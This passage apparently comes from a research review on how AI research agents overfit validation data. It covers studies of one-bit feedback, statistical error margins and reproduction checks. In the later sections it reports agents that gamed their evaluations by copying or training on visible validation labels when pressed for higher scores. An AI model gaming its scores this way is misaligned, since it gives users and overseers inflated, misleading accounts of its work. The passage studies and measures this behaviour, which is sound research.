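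The comparison changed the splits, the scoring and the final choice together, so it can't separate the effects of lucky splits, coding errors and agents that game their own scores, all of which can mislead a search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a bug that gave perfect validation scores regardless of the data. An agent that always builds on its highest-scoring solution will keep building on code with such a bug.

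These results also concern the choice of model, not the accuracy of the winner's score, which can still be too high.

Newer agents also do better when their scoring is consistent. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared many independent attempts with one continuous session, giving each 24 hours. Choosing by validation score instead of test score lowered performance by 6.8 percentile points with independent attempts but only 1.9 with the single session. They suggest that the single session did better because it reused the same validation code.

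*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the absolute difference between validation and test improvements for six agents on 18 research tasks. The difference averaged 0.025 to 0.045, while test improvements averaged 0.13 to 0.19. Because the differences are absolute, they include noise in both directions and don't show whether the validation scores were too high.

### Limiting what an agent can learn

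Bertran and colleagues tested directly how much information about the validation data an agent needs. Their agents, all based on Claude Opus, worked on eight tasks:

- predicting income from census records
- classifying synthetic gene-expression data
- judging the sentiment of film reviews
- classifying images from CIFAR-10
- classifying images from ImageNet
- generating images
- predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer
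- modelling language

The validation sets contained 5,000 to 50,000 cases, or 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) for language modelling.

In one experiment, an "explorer" agent tried up to several hundred versions of its code and saw a numerical validation score for each. Its scores on validation and holdout data stayed close on all eight tasks. Whenever the explorer found a new best model, another agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh "reproducer" agent then received only this summary, the training data and some starter code.

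With 32-token prompts, reproducers matched or beat the explorer in 38 of 41 cases, counting a score up to 5% worse as a match. Without a prompt, they did only as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information. One language-modelling strategy made about 30 changes to the default settings, but 16 tokens naming choices such as the model size and optimiser were enough to reproduce its performance. At eight tokens, performance dropped sharply.

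In the other experiment, the explorer received one bit of feedback per model, indicating whether the model had beaten the best so far. This is a stricter version of the Ladder. On all eight tasks, these explorers did as well on holdout data as those that saw full scores, or slightly better.

### How one-bit feedback limits optimism

One-bit feedback also lets us calculate a limit on overfitting. Suppose an agent may submit up to 50 models and must stop after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, sequences of replies can end in a seventh improvement. With the training data and random seeds fixed, each sequence leads to one model. The agent's adaptive search is therefore equivalent to choosing from a fixed list of about 14 million models.

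For any one model on the list, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its accuracy on $n$ validation cases is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Multiplying by the number of models on the list limits the probability that any of them is that far off. If $T$ is the maximum number of submissions and $\delta_j$ the accepted risk of error for the $j$th improvement, the margin of error is

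$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}.$$

The table gives these margins in percentage points for 50 submissions and seven improvements. Each risk $\delta_j$ is 0.05/7, so all seven margins hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

| Validation cases | First improvement | Seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±17 | ±33 |
| 5,000 | ±2.4 | ±4.7 |
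| 50,000 | ±0.8 | ±1.5 |

With 5,000 cases, the margin only doubles between the first and the seventh improvement. With 100 cases, it is too wide to be useful even for the first model. Bertran and colleagues used a sharper version of the margin for the five classification tasks and got values of about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The differences between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points.

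The guarantee requires the analyst to fix both limits before the search. It also fails if the agent has another source of information about the validation data, for example because its language model was trained on them.

A similar formula applies to short prompts but gives much wider margins. With a 32-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation cases, the margin is about ±20 points. The formula also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. The successful reproductions are therefore good evidence that the explorers did not overfit, but they don't guarantee it.

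### When agents can see the labels

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make their agents overfit by telling them to maximise validation performance "at all costs" and giving them the validation examples themselves. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents often produced this gap by training on the validation examples, which is leakage rather than overfitting through repeated scoring.

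These gains disappeared when reproducers worked from 128-token prompts without the validation data. A reproduction counted as failed if it was more than 5% worse, and by this standard the test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and six of the other 64. An analyst could use the same check by giving a fresh agent the training data and a short description of the winning strategy. A failure is only a warning, because the description may have left out an important detail.

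The stress test changed the instructions and the access to data at the same time, and some tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels, so it can't show which change mattered most. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on instructions. They gave coding agents a validation file with visible labels, and a simulated user kept asking for a higher score on it. In a small test with 200 validation cases, all ten runs reached 100% accuracy on those cases but averaged about 81% on hidden ones.

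In the main experiment, 13 agents worked on 34 tasks and exploited the visible labels in 403 of 1,326 runs, mostly by copying them or training on them. The users had asked for better scores without telling the agents to cheat. In a smaller comparison, agents under strong pressure first exploited the labels in round 4 on average, compared with round 20 under mild pressure.

Explicitly forbidding any use of the labels for training, tuning or prediction reduced the number of runs in which the agent exploited them from all 12 to one. Only reminding the agent that the labels belonged to a held-out test set reduced it to nine. Instructions help, but hiding the labels is safer because the agent then cannot copy them.

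When the labels are hidden from the agent, the main risks are a small validation set and a long search. Bertran and colleagues' results are reassuring about validation sets of 5,000 cases or more, but not about an agent that tunes models on data from 100 hospital patients. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found no harmful overfitting in 72-hour searches on eight graphics processors, but they warn that it could appear as agents get more computing power.

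Hidden data can also become validation data if someone uses them to make choices. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent propose 99 rewrites of its own code and kept each one that beat the best previous grade on hidden data. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, but some of that rise could have been selection optimism. They therefore tested the final version on four separate benchmarks, where it also outperformed the original. To avoid lucky scores, the final version included a rule that penalised candidates far from the median of the top group. The penalty left the candidates in the same order, so it never changed which one the agent chose.
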